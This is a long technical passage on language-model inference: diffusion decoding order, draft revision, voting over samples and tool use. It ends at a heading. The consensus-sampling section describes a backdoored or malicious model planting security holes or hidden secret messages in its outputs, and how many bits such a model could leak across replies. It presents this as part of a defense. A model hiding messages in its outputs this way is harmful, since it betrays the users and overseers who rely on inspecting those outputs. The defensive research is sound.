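Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Flexibility Trap*, had three such models fill blanks one per pass within windows of 32 tokens, either from left to right or in order of confidence. Confidence order was often as good or better with one attempt per problem, but left-to-right order found more solutions with many attempts. Given 1,024 attempts at each of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, LLaDA solved about 35 problems (21.3%) only in left-to-right order and one (0.6%) only in confidence order.

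Both findings can be true if confidence order makes a model's attempts more alike. Suppose one method always solves the same 60% of problems and never the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving each problem. The first solves more problems with one attempt, but with eight attempts the second solves 99.6% and the first still solves 60%.

Ni and colleagues trace the difference to words such as "therefore", "since" and "thus". The model is often uncertain about these words because the reasoning can go in several directions. A left-to-right sampler has to choose a word before it continues, and its choice varies between attempts. A sampler that fills in the most confident positions first skips these words and writes easier text further on. When it returns to them, the later text determines which word fits, so the entropy at these positions is much lower.

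Here, forcing the model to choose at an uncertain point kept more possible solutions open, even though critics of commitment object to such forced choices. E³RL, which uses high uncertainty as a sign of a faulty segment, may therefore delete some segments where the reasoning could usefully branch.

As the team widened the window in which the sampler could choose the order freely, the chance of finding a solution within 8, 32 or 128 attempts fell steadily. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct answers that the model sometimes produces, so Ni and colleagues trained LLaDA on left-to-right attempts. This let them use ordinary reinforcement learning, without the approximations that free order requires. The trained model reached 89.1% on GSM8K and could still fill several blanks per pass.

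Writing several tokens at once is a separate choice from writing them out of order. *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (Makarov, Xu and Kang, 2026) varied the two independently in four open diffusion models. The samplers filled one or several blanks per pass, choosing them either by confidence anywhere in a wide window or only from the left. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model and window in tokens | By confidence, several per pass | By confidence, one per pass | From the left, one per pass | From the left, several per pass |
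|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 8B, 128 | 87.3% | 86.7% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Fast-dLLM v2 7B, 128 | 79.4% | 82.0% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| Nemotron 3B, 256 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 88.0% | 88.1% |
| LLaDA 8B, 256 | 35.5% | 36.2% | 82.2% | 82.3% |

Across all the models and windows, filling blanks in order of confidence lowered accuracy by 3 to 46 points, while filling several blanks per pass changed it by at most two points. In one answer by the smaller Nemotron model, the sampler had already fixed the unit, "miles", when it wrote the "15" to its left.

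Much of the loss came from filling in the end-of-text token too soon. When no blank passes the confidence threshold, the sampler fills the blank where the model is most confident, anywhere in the window. That blank often gets the end-of-text token, and the rest of the answer then has to fit before it. When Makarov and colleagues allowed this token only at the leftmost blank, the smaller Nemotron model recovered from 54.5% to 87.2%. LLaDA recovered only part of its loss, from 35.5% to 57.4%, and Fast-dLLM v2 did not improve, so the order of other tokens also mattered in those models.

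The fallback rule made 11–35% of the choices, but 61–72% of the failures that left-to-right order avoided began with one of those choices. To test whether these choices caused the failures, the team changed only the first step at which a failed attempt departed from left-to-right order, then let the model continue. This repaired more answers than changing a similar earlier step did.

Filling in tokens in order of confidence also saved little time. Models assigned high confidence to most tokens only when the text just to their left was complete, so samplers that worked from the left filled at least 92% as many tokens per pass as confidence-order samplers in all 34 settings.

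The test itself partly caused these losses, because two of the model families had trained on blocks of 32 tokens and the windows here were much wider. With 32-token windows, LLaDA reaches about 77% on GSM8K. The samplers also could not undo a premature end marker, a mistake that overwriting could fix. The experiment shows that freedom to generate tokens in any order does harm when each choice is final.

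### Puzzles where revision wins

Puzzles such as sudoku have no natural left-to-right order. Every cell constrains the others, and a wrong digit may cause a contradiction in a distant part of the grid. An autoregressive model that answers directly has to fill in the top row before it has worked out the bottom one.

In *Breaking Diffusion*, Yu, Byun and colleagues (2026) built a very small model (6 million parameters) that revises complete drafts, and compared it with autoregressive and diffusion models trained on the same puzzles. The table gives Countdown results for four and five starting numbers. The sudoku puzzles come from a hard set, and the mazes require finding a shortest path through a 30 × 30 grid.

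| Model | Countdown, 4 numbers | Countdown, 5 numbers | Sudoku | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, autoregressive, 13 billion parameters | 51.1% | 7.4% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| UDLM, uniform-state diffusion, 6 million | 73.3% | 6.7% | 65.5% | 0.0% |
| LDDM, masked diffusion, 6 million | 56.3% | 10.3% | 24.1% | 39.3% |
| Draft revision, 6 million | 87.6% | 44.4% | 93.9% | 73.0% |

The draft-revising model beat LLaMA, an autoregressive model about 2,000 times its size, on every puzzle. However, LLaMA dates from 2023 and learned to write the solution directly. The comparison does not include an autoregressive model that first explores options in a chain of thought, where it could try several assignments and discard them.

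UDLM can also change any token, yet it did no better than LLaMA on the harder Countdown puzzles and solved none of the mazes, so the ability to overwrite does not explain the whole result. The new model differs from UDLM in how it decides whether to keep a change.

#### Keeping only the better draft

In each round, the model damages part of its current draft with random tokens, repairs the whole draft over a few passes, and scores the result. If the new draft scores better, the model keeps it. Otherwise it goes back to the old draft and tries again.

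The score comes from the same network and measures how well each token fits the rest of the draft. The network's ordinary predictions measure this poorly because it learned from texts in which visible tokens are often correct, so it tends to predict whatever token is already there. In the draft "2 + 3 = 6", suppose the rest of the text makes 5 five times as likely as 6. If a visible 6 is ten times as likely when the correct token is 6 as when it is 5, the network will still give 6 twice the probability of 5.

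Yu and colleagues know the rate at which their program damaged the training texts, so they can calculate this bias and divide it out. That leaves the five-to-one preference for 5. They write $\hat{e}_i(s_i)$ for the corrected probability of token $s_i$ given everything else, and add up over the L positions of the draft:

$$E(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \hat{e}_i(s_i)$$

This total is an energy, and lower values mean a more coherent draft. The model is a small working example of the energy-based approach. To compare two drafts, it only needs to know which has the lower energy, so it never has to turn energies into probabilities, the step that makes whole-text models hard to use for generation. A low energy does not prove that an answer is correct, since a coherent draft can still be wrong.

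Removing parts of the method showed how much the comparison step matters. All three versions below had the same amount of computation.

| Version | Countdown, 5 numbers | Sudoku | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every revision | 24.0% | 68.6% | 70.3% |
| Start again each round and keep the best draft | 30.6% | 77.0% | 66.2% |
| Revise the best draft and keep improvements | 44.4% | 93.9% | 73.0% |

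On Countdown and sudoku, revising without judging the result lost much of the benefit. Similarly, in the self-correction studies by Huang's team, GPT-4 became less accurate when it reviewed its answers without an answer key. But the small model's own score was good enough for judging its drafts on these puzzles, perhaps because the rules make most wrong drafts internally inconsistent, which is not guaranteed in ordinary reasoning.

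TRM, a specialized model that repeatedly updates its internal state as well as its answer, did even better on the mazes, at 85.3%. Its sudoku score is not comparable because it trained on far fewer puzzles.

It is unclear whether energy-based revision works for general text. Miranda argues that an informative comparison would hold model size, data and computation fixed, because large laboratories can also reduce errors in autoregressive models by increasing these. He proposes converting a pretrained language model into an energy-based one, and his group has begun this work.

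DiffusionGemma's sudoku results suggest that a model that can revise its output still has to learn the rules of such puzzles through training before it can solve them. The released model solved none of the puzzles in Google's test. After further training on sudoku, it solved 84.4% and needed about 11 passes instead of 41.

### Combining the two ways of writing

If left-to-right writing is good at making decisions that later steps depend on, and diffusion is fast at filling in text, a system could use the first to plan and the second to write the rest. In *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, St Sauver (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an autoregressive model, write a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem, then put the plan in LLaDA's prompt, where it stayed fixed during generation. For comparison, he gave the same plans to LLaMA 3.1, an autoregressive model of the same size as LLaDA.

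| Test | LLaDA alone | LLaDA with plan | LLaMA 3.1 alone | LLaMA 3.1 with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.6% | 87.2% | 82.0% | 87.7% |
| HumanEval (Python programs) | 37.2% | 50.0% | 45.7% | 47.0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 35.8% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 49.6% |
| Countdown | 19.1% | 31.2% | 19.1% | 31.2% |

St Sauver explains LLaDA's larger gains on the first two tests as a coordination problem. A diffusion model has to fit distant parts of an answer together while most of the text is still blank, and a plan gives every position something fixed to agree with. However, the autoregressive model gained slightly more on competition mathematics, and the two models gained equally on Countdown.

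The plans also came from Claude, a far stronger model. Plans that LLaDA wrote itself hardly changed its accuracy, and plans from smaller Llama models reduced it. A plan with the wrong strategy lowered accuracy by 16.3 points, while one with altered numbers lowered it by only 1.1. LLaDA was therefore following the strategy and not copying an answer, but Claude may have done the difficult part of the reasoning. On small sudoku grids, plans gave little or no benefit, and they lowered accuracy when outputs were shorter. This fits the view that such puzzles do not break down into a sequence of steps.

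The roles can also be reversed, with diffusion producing the draft and an autoregressive model checking it. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (2026) describes Uno, a method that adds a small set of diffusion weights to an autoregressive model. With these weights switched on, the network turns random tokens into a draft of the next stretch of text. The original weights then check the whole draft in one pass, so the network can accept several tokens in the time it would need to write one, and it replaces the first token it rejects.

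The final text follows the same probabilities as if the autoregressive model had written every token, so the speedup doesn't reduce quality. Uno runs up to three times as fast as the base model, and up to twice as fast at the largest batch size the model supports. Training the extra weights takes orders of magnitude fewer tokens than training the original ones. The K2-Horizon family of open models uses the method, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the left-to-right weights as the ones that determine output quality.

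In Uno, the diffusion model can revise its draft freely, but a token is final once the autoregressive weights accept it. Uno gains speed by giving up the ability to overwrite accepted tokens, whereas DiffusionGemma traded accuracy for speed. Uno is therefore not evidence that revision improves reasoning.

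## Drawing many answers and keeping what they agree on

A program can also leave each text unchanged and run the model on the same question again. Each run starts from the same prompt but draws different tokens, so an early choice that ruins one answer may not occur in the next.

A single answer is one draw from the model's probabilities and reveals little about the other answers it could have given. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of runs and gives one particular wrong answer in the others. A user who asks once gets the wrong answer 40% of the time, and the text may give no sign of the error. The majority answer is correct 85% of the time with 25 runs and 98% of the time with 101. The model's probabilities therefore favor the correct answer, though a single sample often doesn't show this.

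### Voting on final answers

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the simplest use of this idea, self-consistency, in 2022. The model writes N chains of thought at a temperature above zero, and a program ignores the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. The chains don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), using 40 chains raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

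Voting can help even a model that is usually wrong, as long as the right answer is more common than any single wrong answer. For example, if the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% evenly over seven wrong answers, 40 chains produce about 12 votes for the right answer and 4 for each wrong one.

When a wrong answer is more common, extra samples do harm. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the resulting limit the modal ceiling. As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. Consider a question that the model answers correctly 40% of the time, with a single wrong answer taking the other 60%:

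| Samples | Majority answer is correct | At least one sample is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 35% | 78% |
| 9 | 27% | 99% |
| 41 | 10% | Over 99.9% |

The last column is Pass@k, also called coverage. It never falls as samples are added, but a higher value helps a user who receives one answer only if some method can pick out the correct sample. Best-of-many sampling chooses the answer that scores best on some check, so its success depends on the check.

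*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares several ways of choosing from the same samples. A small model answered 512 GSM8K questions 32 times each. A single sample was correct 20.9% of the time and the majority answer 45.5%, while a perfect verifier, which recognises any correct answer, reached 77.2%. Voting therefore achieved less than half of the possible gain over a single sample. Selecting by answer format alone reached 21.3%, hardly better than a random sample.

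*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a general version of this point. More samples make a correct candidate more likely to appear, but they don't provide new information about which candidate is correct. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as running a program or a proof checker.

Weak checks can also fail to identify correct samples. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), models wrote many candidate programs and the tests for choosing among them. Even with the best possible use of the test results, accuracy was 5 to 19 points below the share of tasks with a correct candidate, depending on the benchmark. On BigCodeBench, right and wrong programs often behaved identically on the generated tests, so no selection rule based on those tests could separate them. On LiveCodeBench, 57% of tasks had no correct candidate even after 500 attempts, so neither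 voting nor a perfect verifier could have solved them.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how many attempts will be enough. Suppose a model has a 40% chance per attempt of solving each problem in half of a set, and never solves the rest. Its average accuracy is 20%. If every problem were equally hard, the model would solve 89% of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solves just under 50%, because more attempts don't help with the half it can't solve. Bay and Yearick prove that differences in difficulty always make the share of problems solved at least once lower than an estimate that assumes equal difficulty.

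### How much voting adds to reasoning models

Reasoning models already check their work within a chain, and they get many benchmark questions right in one attempt, so voting has fewer errors to correct. Loo (2025) tested this in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 was 98% with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, using about 15 times as many tokens as one sample. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained only 0.4 points from 20 samples on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents.

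Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate fell from 2% to 0.4%, which is a small gain in accuracy but eliminated most of the few errors the model made. The drop amounts to at most eight problems, too few to measure the effect precisely. Loo also had another model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so some of Flash-Lite's decline beyond 15 samples may come from the selecting model's mistakes.

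Voting still helps on harder problems. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) collected at least 80 answers per problem from each of 11 open models. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the vote's accuracy was still rising between 10 and 100 samples on all four benchmarks. To use fewer samples, the paper's method varies the number by question. After each new answer, a program estimates how likely the leading answer is to be the one the model would give most often over unlimited samples, and stops when the evidence is strong enough. It can therefore stop after the first few answers if they agree, and continues if they are split.

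Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of reasoning on voting by comparing models with themselves. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B can run with thinking on or off using the same weights. Each model answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times in both modes. Althoubi then calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same question are identical. If n samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer a, this is

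$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If five samples are wrong, four with the answer 12 and one with the answer 15, then C, the chance that two wrong samples picked at random agree, is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. If all five wrong answers differ, C is zero, and even two correct samples would win the vote.

Thinking raised C in all ten pairs of model and benchmark, so a reasoning model that is wrong is more likely to be wrong in the same way each time. On MATH-500, for example, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8B model. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only questions on which both modes had made at least two errors, so thinking leaving the harder questions unsolved does not fully explain it.

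Thinking also made the models wrong less often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Voting matters mostly on questions where fewer than half of the samples are correct, since a correct majority wins anyway. These made up 36.9% of questions with thinking off and 13.6% with it on. Across the eight models and modes in the study, taking eight samples raised MATH-500 scores by 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. The reasoning models had fewer errors to remove, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups.

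Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers the model seemed more confident about, using signals such as token probabilities and the length of the chain. None of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than counting votes equally. The weighted and equal votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. In the 8B model with thinking on, a high probability for the answer token predicted that the answer was wrong.

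### When the samples share an error

Researchers often describe these failures as correlated errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), an account of a mathematics competition for AI systems, uses a formula from survey statistics. If the errors of N attempts have an average correlation of ρ, the attempts are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6. The competition team tried to lower ρ by telling the attempts to use different strategies, such as working backwards or starting with small cases, but this did not work.

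The formula can mislead when used to count votes. Bay and Yearick use it to estimate how precisely repeated attempts measure a model's score, and keep this separate from choosing an answer. They found that attempts at the same problem are almost independent. The correlation comes from mixing easy problems, where most attempts succeed, with hard ones, where most fail. So when voting on a question fails, it is because a wrong answer is the most probable one.

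Voting can make a correct answer less likely on most questions and still raise average accuracy. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from each of two small models on each of the 198 multiple-choice questions in GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single sample, voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama-3-8B's from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Most of these losses were small. For a question that a model gets right 10% of the time, voting lowers the chance of a correct answer to nearly zero, while for one where the correct answer leads with 40%, voting can raise it to nearly 100%.

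Agreement among the samples did not show which majority answers could be trusted. On the questions where each model's samples agreed most, the majority answer was correct 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing. These are weak models on a very hard test, so the figures do not carry over to the best current models, but they show that a model can give the same answer almost every time without good grounds for it.

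Samples from different models might share fewer errors than samples from one model. In Komiyama and colleagues' data, GPT-OSS-20B reached 90.0% on the 2025 AIME with unlimited voting and the smaller Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 reached 73.0%, but a weighted mixture of the two reached 93.3%, a gain of only one problem out of 30 over the stronger model. A weaker model can help if it makes mistakes on different questions. Suppose the stronger model gives the right answer to a question 45% of the time and one wrong answer 55% of the time, while the weaker model gives them 60% and 10% of the time. With equal weights, the right answer gets 52.5% of the votes and the wrong one gets 32.5%.

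Other tests found that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models are more likely to choose the same wrong answer if both are accurate or if they come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

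Agreement between models can still help in deciding when not to answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a panel of four models from different families that gave an answer only when all four agreed. On MATH-500, the panel answered 85% of the problems and was right on 99.5% of those. On the 2024 AIME, it answered only ten problems, a third of the total, and got them all right. But unanimous answers were correct only 76.9% of the time on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Agreement was much weaker evidence on these multiple-choice tests than in competition mathematics, where there are many possible wrong answers.

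### Voting at every step

Voting on final answers does little for a task of a thousand steps if nearly every attempt contains a mistake. If each of n steps fails independently with probability e, and any failed step makes the answer wrong, the chance of a correct answer is (1 − e)^n. The sampled answers may then all be wrong in different places. Voting on each step before moving to the next reduces e.

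*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The reasoning models in Apple's study had begun to fail at seven or eight disks. The paper's system, MAKER, makes a separate request for every move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The program repeats the request until one reply has appeared k more times than any other, then uses that reply to write the next prompt.

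Suppose each reply is correct with probability p and all wrong replies are identical, which is the worst case. The probability that the correct reply wins the vote is

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

To see why, take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct reply k votes ahead. Changing every correct vote to wrong and every wrong vote to correct gives a sequence that ends with the wrong reply k ahead. Because the original has k more correct votes than wrong ones, the change multiplies its probability by ((1 − p)/p)^k. This pairs every sequence in which the correct reply wins with one in which the wrong reply wins, so the odds of the correct reply winning are p^k to (1 − p)^k.

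With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote picks the wrong move about once in 970,000 steps. The chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is the chance of getting one right raised to the power of 1,048,575, or about 34%. A lead of 4 votes reduces the error rate by another factor of 99 and raises the chance to about 99%. Without voting, the chance would be about 1 in 10^4577.

Each extra vote in the required lead divides the error rate by the same factor, so the lead and the number of votes needed per step grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. The total number of votes therefore grows only slightly faster than the length of the task. With replies that are only 90% accurate, a lead of 8 votes would complete the task about 98% of the time.

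For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model that does not write a long chain of thought. Its error rate was around one in a thousand, so a three-vote lead was enough, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. More expensive reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more.

The formula assumes that a step is no more likely to fail again after failing once. In an early test on 10,000 random steps, no step failed in both of two runs. During the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than chance would predict, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Many of these errors came from unusually long or badly formatted replies. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. MAKER discards both kinds of reply and asks again, which removed many of the repeated errors.

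Voting usually fails on a step where the model is usually wrong. If the model picks the right move 40% of the time, voting with a required lead of 3 selects that move 23% of the time, and with a lead of 10, less than 2% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé used a lead of 3 on Checkers Jumping, where o4-mini is usually wrong on a few steps. Voting raised its success rate from 14% to 76% with 11 pieces on each side and from 0% to 16% with 12, but it never succeeded with 13.

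MAKER's task also came already divided into steps. The prompt gave the strategy, the position contained everything needed to choose the next move, and replies could be compared by exact match. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could have produced the same moves. They used the puzzle to measure how reliably a model can carry out known instructions, and leave finding the steps to future work. In an early experiment on multiplying large numbers, models also voted on how to divide up the task, and the team calls the results promising.

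The method needs a finely divided task to keep its cost down. If one request covered many moves, two replies would match only if every move in them matched. According to the team's formula, at 99% accuracy per move, asking for 1,000 moves at a time would cost more than 10,000 times as much as asking for one at a time.

Many harder tasks consist of claims that depend on one another. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) gives the example of a short proof in which one step wrongly turns 2k + 2j into 2(k + j + 1). Several models check single steps, others check whether groups of steps fit together, and combining their results locates the flaw. The paper's theory predicts how many claims such a network can settle when some checks return nothing. It assumes that every result returned is right, so it does not cover errors that the checkers share.

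### Consensus sampling

Voting requires answers that match, but two long texts almost never do. To make outputs safer, *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead compares the probabilities that several models give to the same text. A hidden fault or a malicious designer could cause a model to put a security hole in a program or a secret message in an ordinary-looking image, and in some cases no inspection of the output can reveal this. But an output made to carry a secret may be far more probable under the model that produced it than under any other.

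The user supplies several models and two numbers. The number s is how many of the models the user is willing to assume are safe, without knowing which, and R is the maximum number of rounds. Each round works as follows:

1. The algorithm picks one of the m models at random and samples an output y from it.
2. It computes the probability that every model gives to y.
3. It returns y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all of them. Otherwise it starts another round.

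If no round succeeds, the algorithm abstains. Suppose three models choose among the outputs A, B and C, and s is 2:

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of all three | Average of the two smallest | Chance of acceptance if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.367 | 0.25 | 68% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 75% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0% |

The algorithm never returns C, although Model 3 almost always proposes it, because neither of the other models would ever have produced it. The chance of returning a particular output in any one round is its average over the two smallest probabilities, 0.25 each for A and B. These add up to Z = 0.5, the chance that a round succeeds. The chance of abstaining after R rounds is

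$$P(\text{abstain}) = (1-Z)^R$$

which is 12.5% for three rounds.

The guarantee on risk holds for any set U of outputs that someone might consider unsafe, even if nobody has defined it in advance. If $u_1, \dots, u_s$ are the chances that the s safest models produce something in U, the algorithm's own chance of doing so satisfies

$$P(\text{unsafe}) \le \frac{R}{s}\,(u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_s)$$

The proof starts with a single round, where the chance of returning y is the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to it. That average cannot exceed the average over any s models, including the s safest. Summing over all unsafe outputs shows that the risk of one round is at most the average risk of the s safest models, and R rounds carry at most R times that risk. If two models each produce unsafe text once in a million replies, three rounds produce it at most three times in a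 million, whatever the third model does.

The same rule can discard the best answer. If C were the correct solution to a hard problem and only Model 3 could find it, the algorithm would never return it. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation because a uniquely capable model might also be the malicious one. Consensus sampling therefore cannot replace self-consistency, which tries to raise accuracy.

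#### The probability of a whole text

Step 2 requires the probability of a complete output. A left-to-right model can compute this by reading the finished text once and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so the factorisation that critics regard as a limitation makes the check practical. The check loses this advantage when a reasoning model's chain of thought is hidden, because the probability of the visible answer is then a sum over every chain that could lead to it. Comparing each chain together with its answer avoids the sum, but two models are less likely to assign similar probabilities to the same long chain.

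#### Overlap between models

If the safe models rarely agree on what is probable, Z is small and the algorithm nearly always abstains. With Z = 0.001, it abstains 99.7% of the time when run for three rounds. Lowering that rate to 10% would take about 2,300 rounds, and the bound on risk would grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Long texts from independently trained models may overlap very little. Even different punctuation habits can add up over many sentences, though a model may partly compensate by continuing the convention a text already uses. Short, tightly specified answers, such as yes or no or a chemical formula, allow more overlap. Kalai and colleagues suggest ways to increase overlap in longer texts, such as having several large models write short hints for one small, trusted model, which then writes the answer.

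One test of consensus sampling used images, because an image model can also generate its output token by token. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of Janus-Pro-7B, an open image model, and the third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

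These rates are consistent with the formula, which gives 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% when two sources are identical and the third shares nothing with them. But identical sources overlap completely, so the test did not include the main difficulty for language models. The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time. Each reply can leak up to log₂(R + 1) bits, or 2 bits with three rounds, so a malicious model could leak a longer secret over many replies.

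*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents a successor, Reliable Consensus Sampling, that never abstains. It records every rejected output and its chance of acceptance. If all R rounds fail, it takes the outputs that came closest to acceptance, excludes for each one the s models that give it the lowest probability, and returns the output to which the remaining models give the most probability. In the paper's experiments, this produced safe answers more often than the original algorithm at about the same speed. A further variant uses feedback to identify unsafe replies. It finds the model that gave such a reply the highest probability and stops using that model for similar prompts.

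Always answering weakens the guarantee by adding a term to the bound on risk, (1 − Z)^R times the chance that the final choice is unsafe. This term is negligible when the models overlap well and R is large, but when Z is 0.001 and R is 3, it nearly equals the chance that the final choice is unsafe. In the example with outputs A, B and C, all three rounds draw C 2.7% of the time. Reliable Consensus Sampling then returns C, while the original algorithm would abstain.

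## Tools and grounding in outside information

A tool call can supply information about which answer is correct, whereas sampling the model more often adds none. The model stops writing, an outside program runs, and the program's output enters the text. The program may be a calculator, a Python interpreter, a search engine or a proof checker.

*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) traces reasoning with code to 2023, when Chen and colleagues and Gao and colleagues had models write programs for a computer to run. Yao and colleagues then mixed tool calls into the reasoning, and Schick and colleagues let models decide when to call a tool. More recent systems learn to use an interpreter through reinforcement learning that rewards correct results.

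### What happens during a tool call

The model writes a tool call one token at a time, like any other text. When the call is complete, the software running the model stops sampling, passes the call to the tool, and adds the tool's output to the text as tokens. The next forward pass processes these tokens like all the others. Because the model did not choose them, some training methods, such as Search-R1, leave retrieved tokens out of the training objective.

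*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) gives an example from a mathematics competition. A polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b, and all its corners lie on a circle of radius a + b. For how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, can such a polygon exist?

The model began without the tool. The sides must go round the circle exactly once, so with x = a/(a + b) it derived the condition

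$$m \arcsin\frac{x}{2} + n \arcsin\frac{1-x}{2} = \pi$$

No simple formula gives x, so the model wrote a short program to test all 10,000 pairs. For each pair, the program calculated the difference between the two sides of the equation at both ends of two ranges, one below x = ½ and one above it. (At x = ½ the lengths would be equal, which the problem forbids.) If the difference changes sign between the ends of a range, that range contains a solution. The interpreter returned 940, which the model gave as its answer.

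A short argument confirms the number. When a is almost zero, b almost equals the radius, and six sides of length b go round the circle, as in a regular hexagon. The same is true of a when b is almost zero. If n is below 6 and m is above 6, the sides fall short of a full turn at one extreme and overshoot at the other, so they fit exactly somewhere in between. The same holds with m and n exchanged. Every other pair either always falls short or always overshoots. That leaves 5 × 94 pairs each way, or 940 in total.

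The model's program would have missed any pair for which the difference crossed zero twice within one range. Only the shape of this particular equation rules that out, and the model never made that argument. The interpreter did the arithmetic reliably, but the model still chose what to calculate.

### What a running program adds

LeCun's complaint that a model's computation equals its size times the number of tokens does not hold once the model can call a program. A loop over ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, and the computer runs it between one token and the next. The theorem of Lin, Jaech and colleagues about logical formulas and their solutions also assumes limited computation per token. A model that calls a solver can exceed that limit by waiting for an exponentially long search to finish. The search still takes exponential time, but it runs outside the model.

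Lin and Xu tried to turn the advantage into a theorem. Reinforcement learning on text alone mainly changes the probabilities of texts that the model could already produce, and cannot add one whose probability is zero. A softmax never gives exactly zero, so they count a text as within reach only if its probability is at least some threshold ε. They then consider a problem whose solution includes the output of a random oracle, an imaginary device that returns a random string of k bits for each new input and always repeats it for the same input. A model that can query the oracle copies the string. A model without it has to guess, which gives

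$$P_{\text{text}}(y) = P_{\text{tool}}(y) \cdot 2^{-k}$$

for a solution text y. With 256 bits, the guess succeeds about once in 10^77 attempts, so for a suitable ε only the model with the tool can reach the solution.

This proves that a tool can supply information that no amount of reasoning would produce. The proof does not extend to computation, because a model can work out an ordinary function step by step in its chain of thought. For computation, Lin and Xu argue from the number of tokens required. Checking ten million numbers in words would take at least ten million tokens, more than any practical limit allows, while the program stays the same length however many numbers it checks.

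The number of tokens a tool saves depends on where the data are. Lin and Xu give the example of solving 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns with one call to a numerical library. The call takes a few tokens if the million coefficients are in a file, but over a million if the model has to copy them from its prompt into the program. Lin and Xu's theorem also compares ways of carrying out the same algorithm, and a problem may be solvable by a different method. The hexagon argument, for example, replaces 10,000 numerical tests with a few sentences.

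At ten tokens per move, writing out the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi solution would take roughly 330,000 tokens, while the programs that models wrote for Lawsen needed fewer than 5,000. In *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen argues that the puzzle's length overstates its difficulty, because choosing each move takes hardly any work. The models in Apple's tests failed to carry out the steps even with the algorithm in the prompt, and Shojaee and colleagues later found the same for Checkers Jumping. When a model writes a program instead, an interpreter carries out the steps.

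Tools can also make up for a network's limited memory. Mamba, unlike a transformer, compresses everything it has processed into a state of fixed size, so it can lose details of a long text. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) gave such networks a command that returns every place in the text where a pattern occurs. The networks learned to work through graphs of linked variables, written as Python code, and the method they learned also worked on graphs with 1,000 nodes.

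### Accuracy with and without an interpreter

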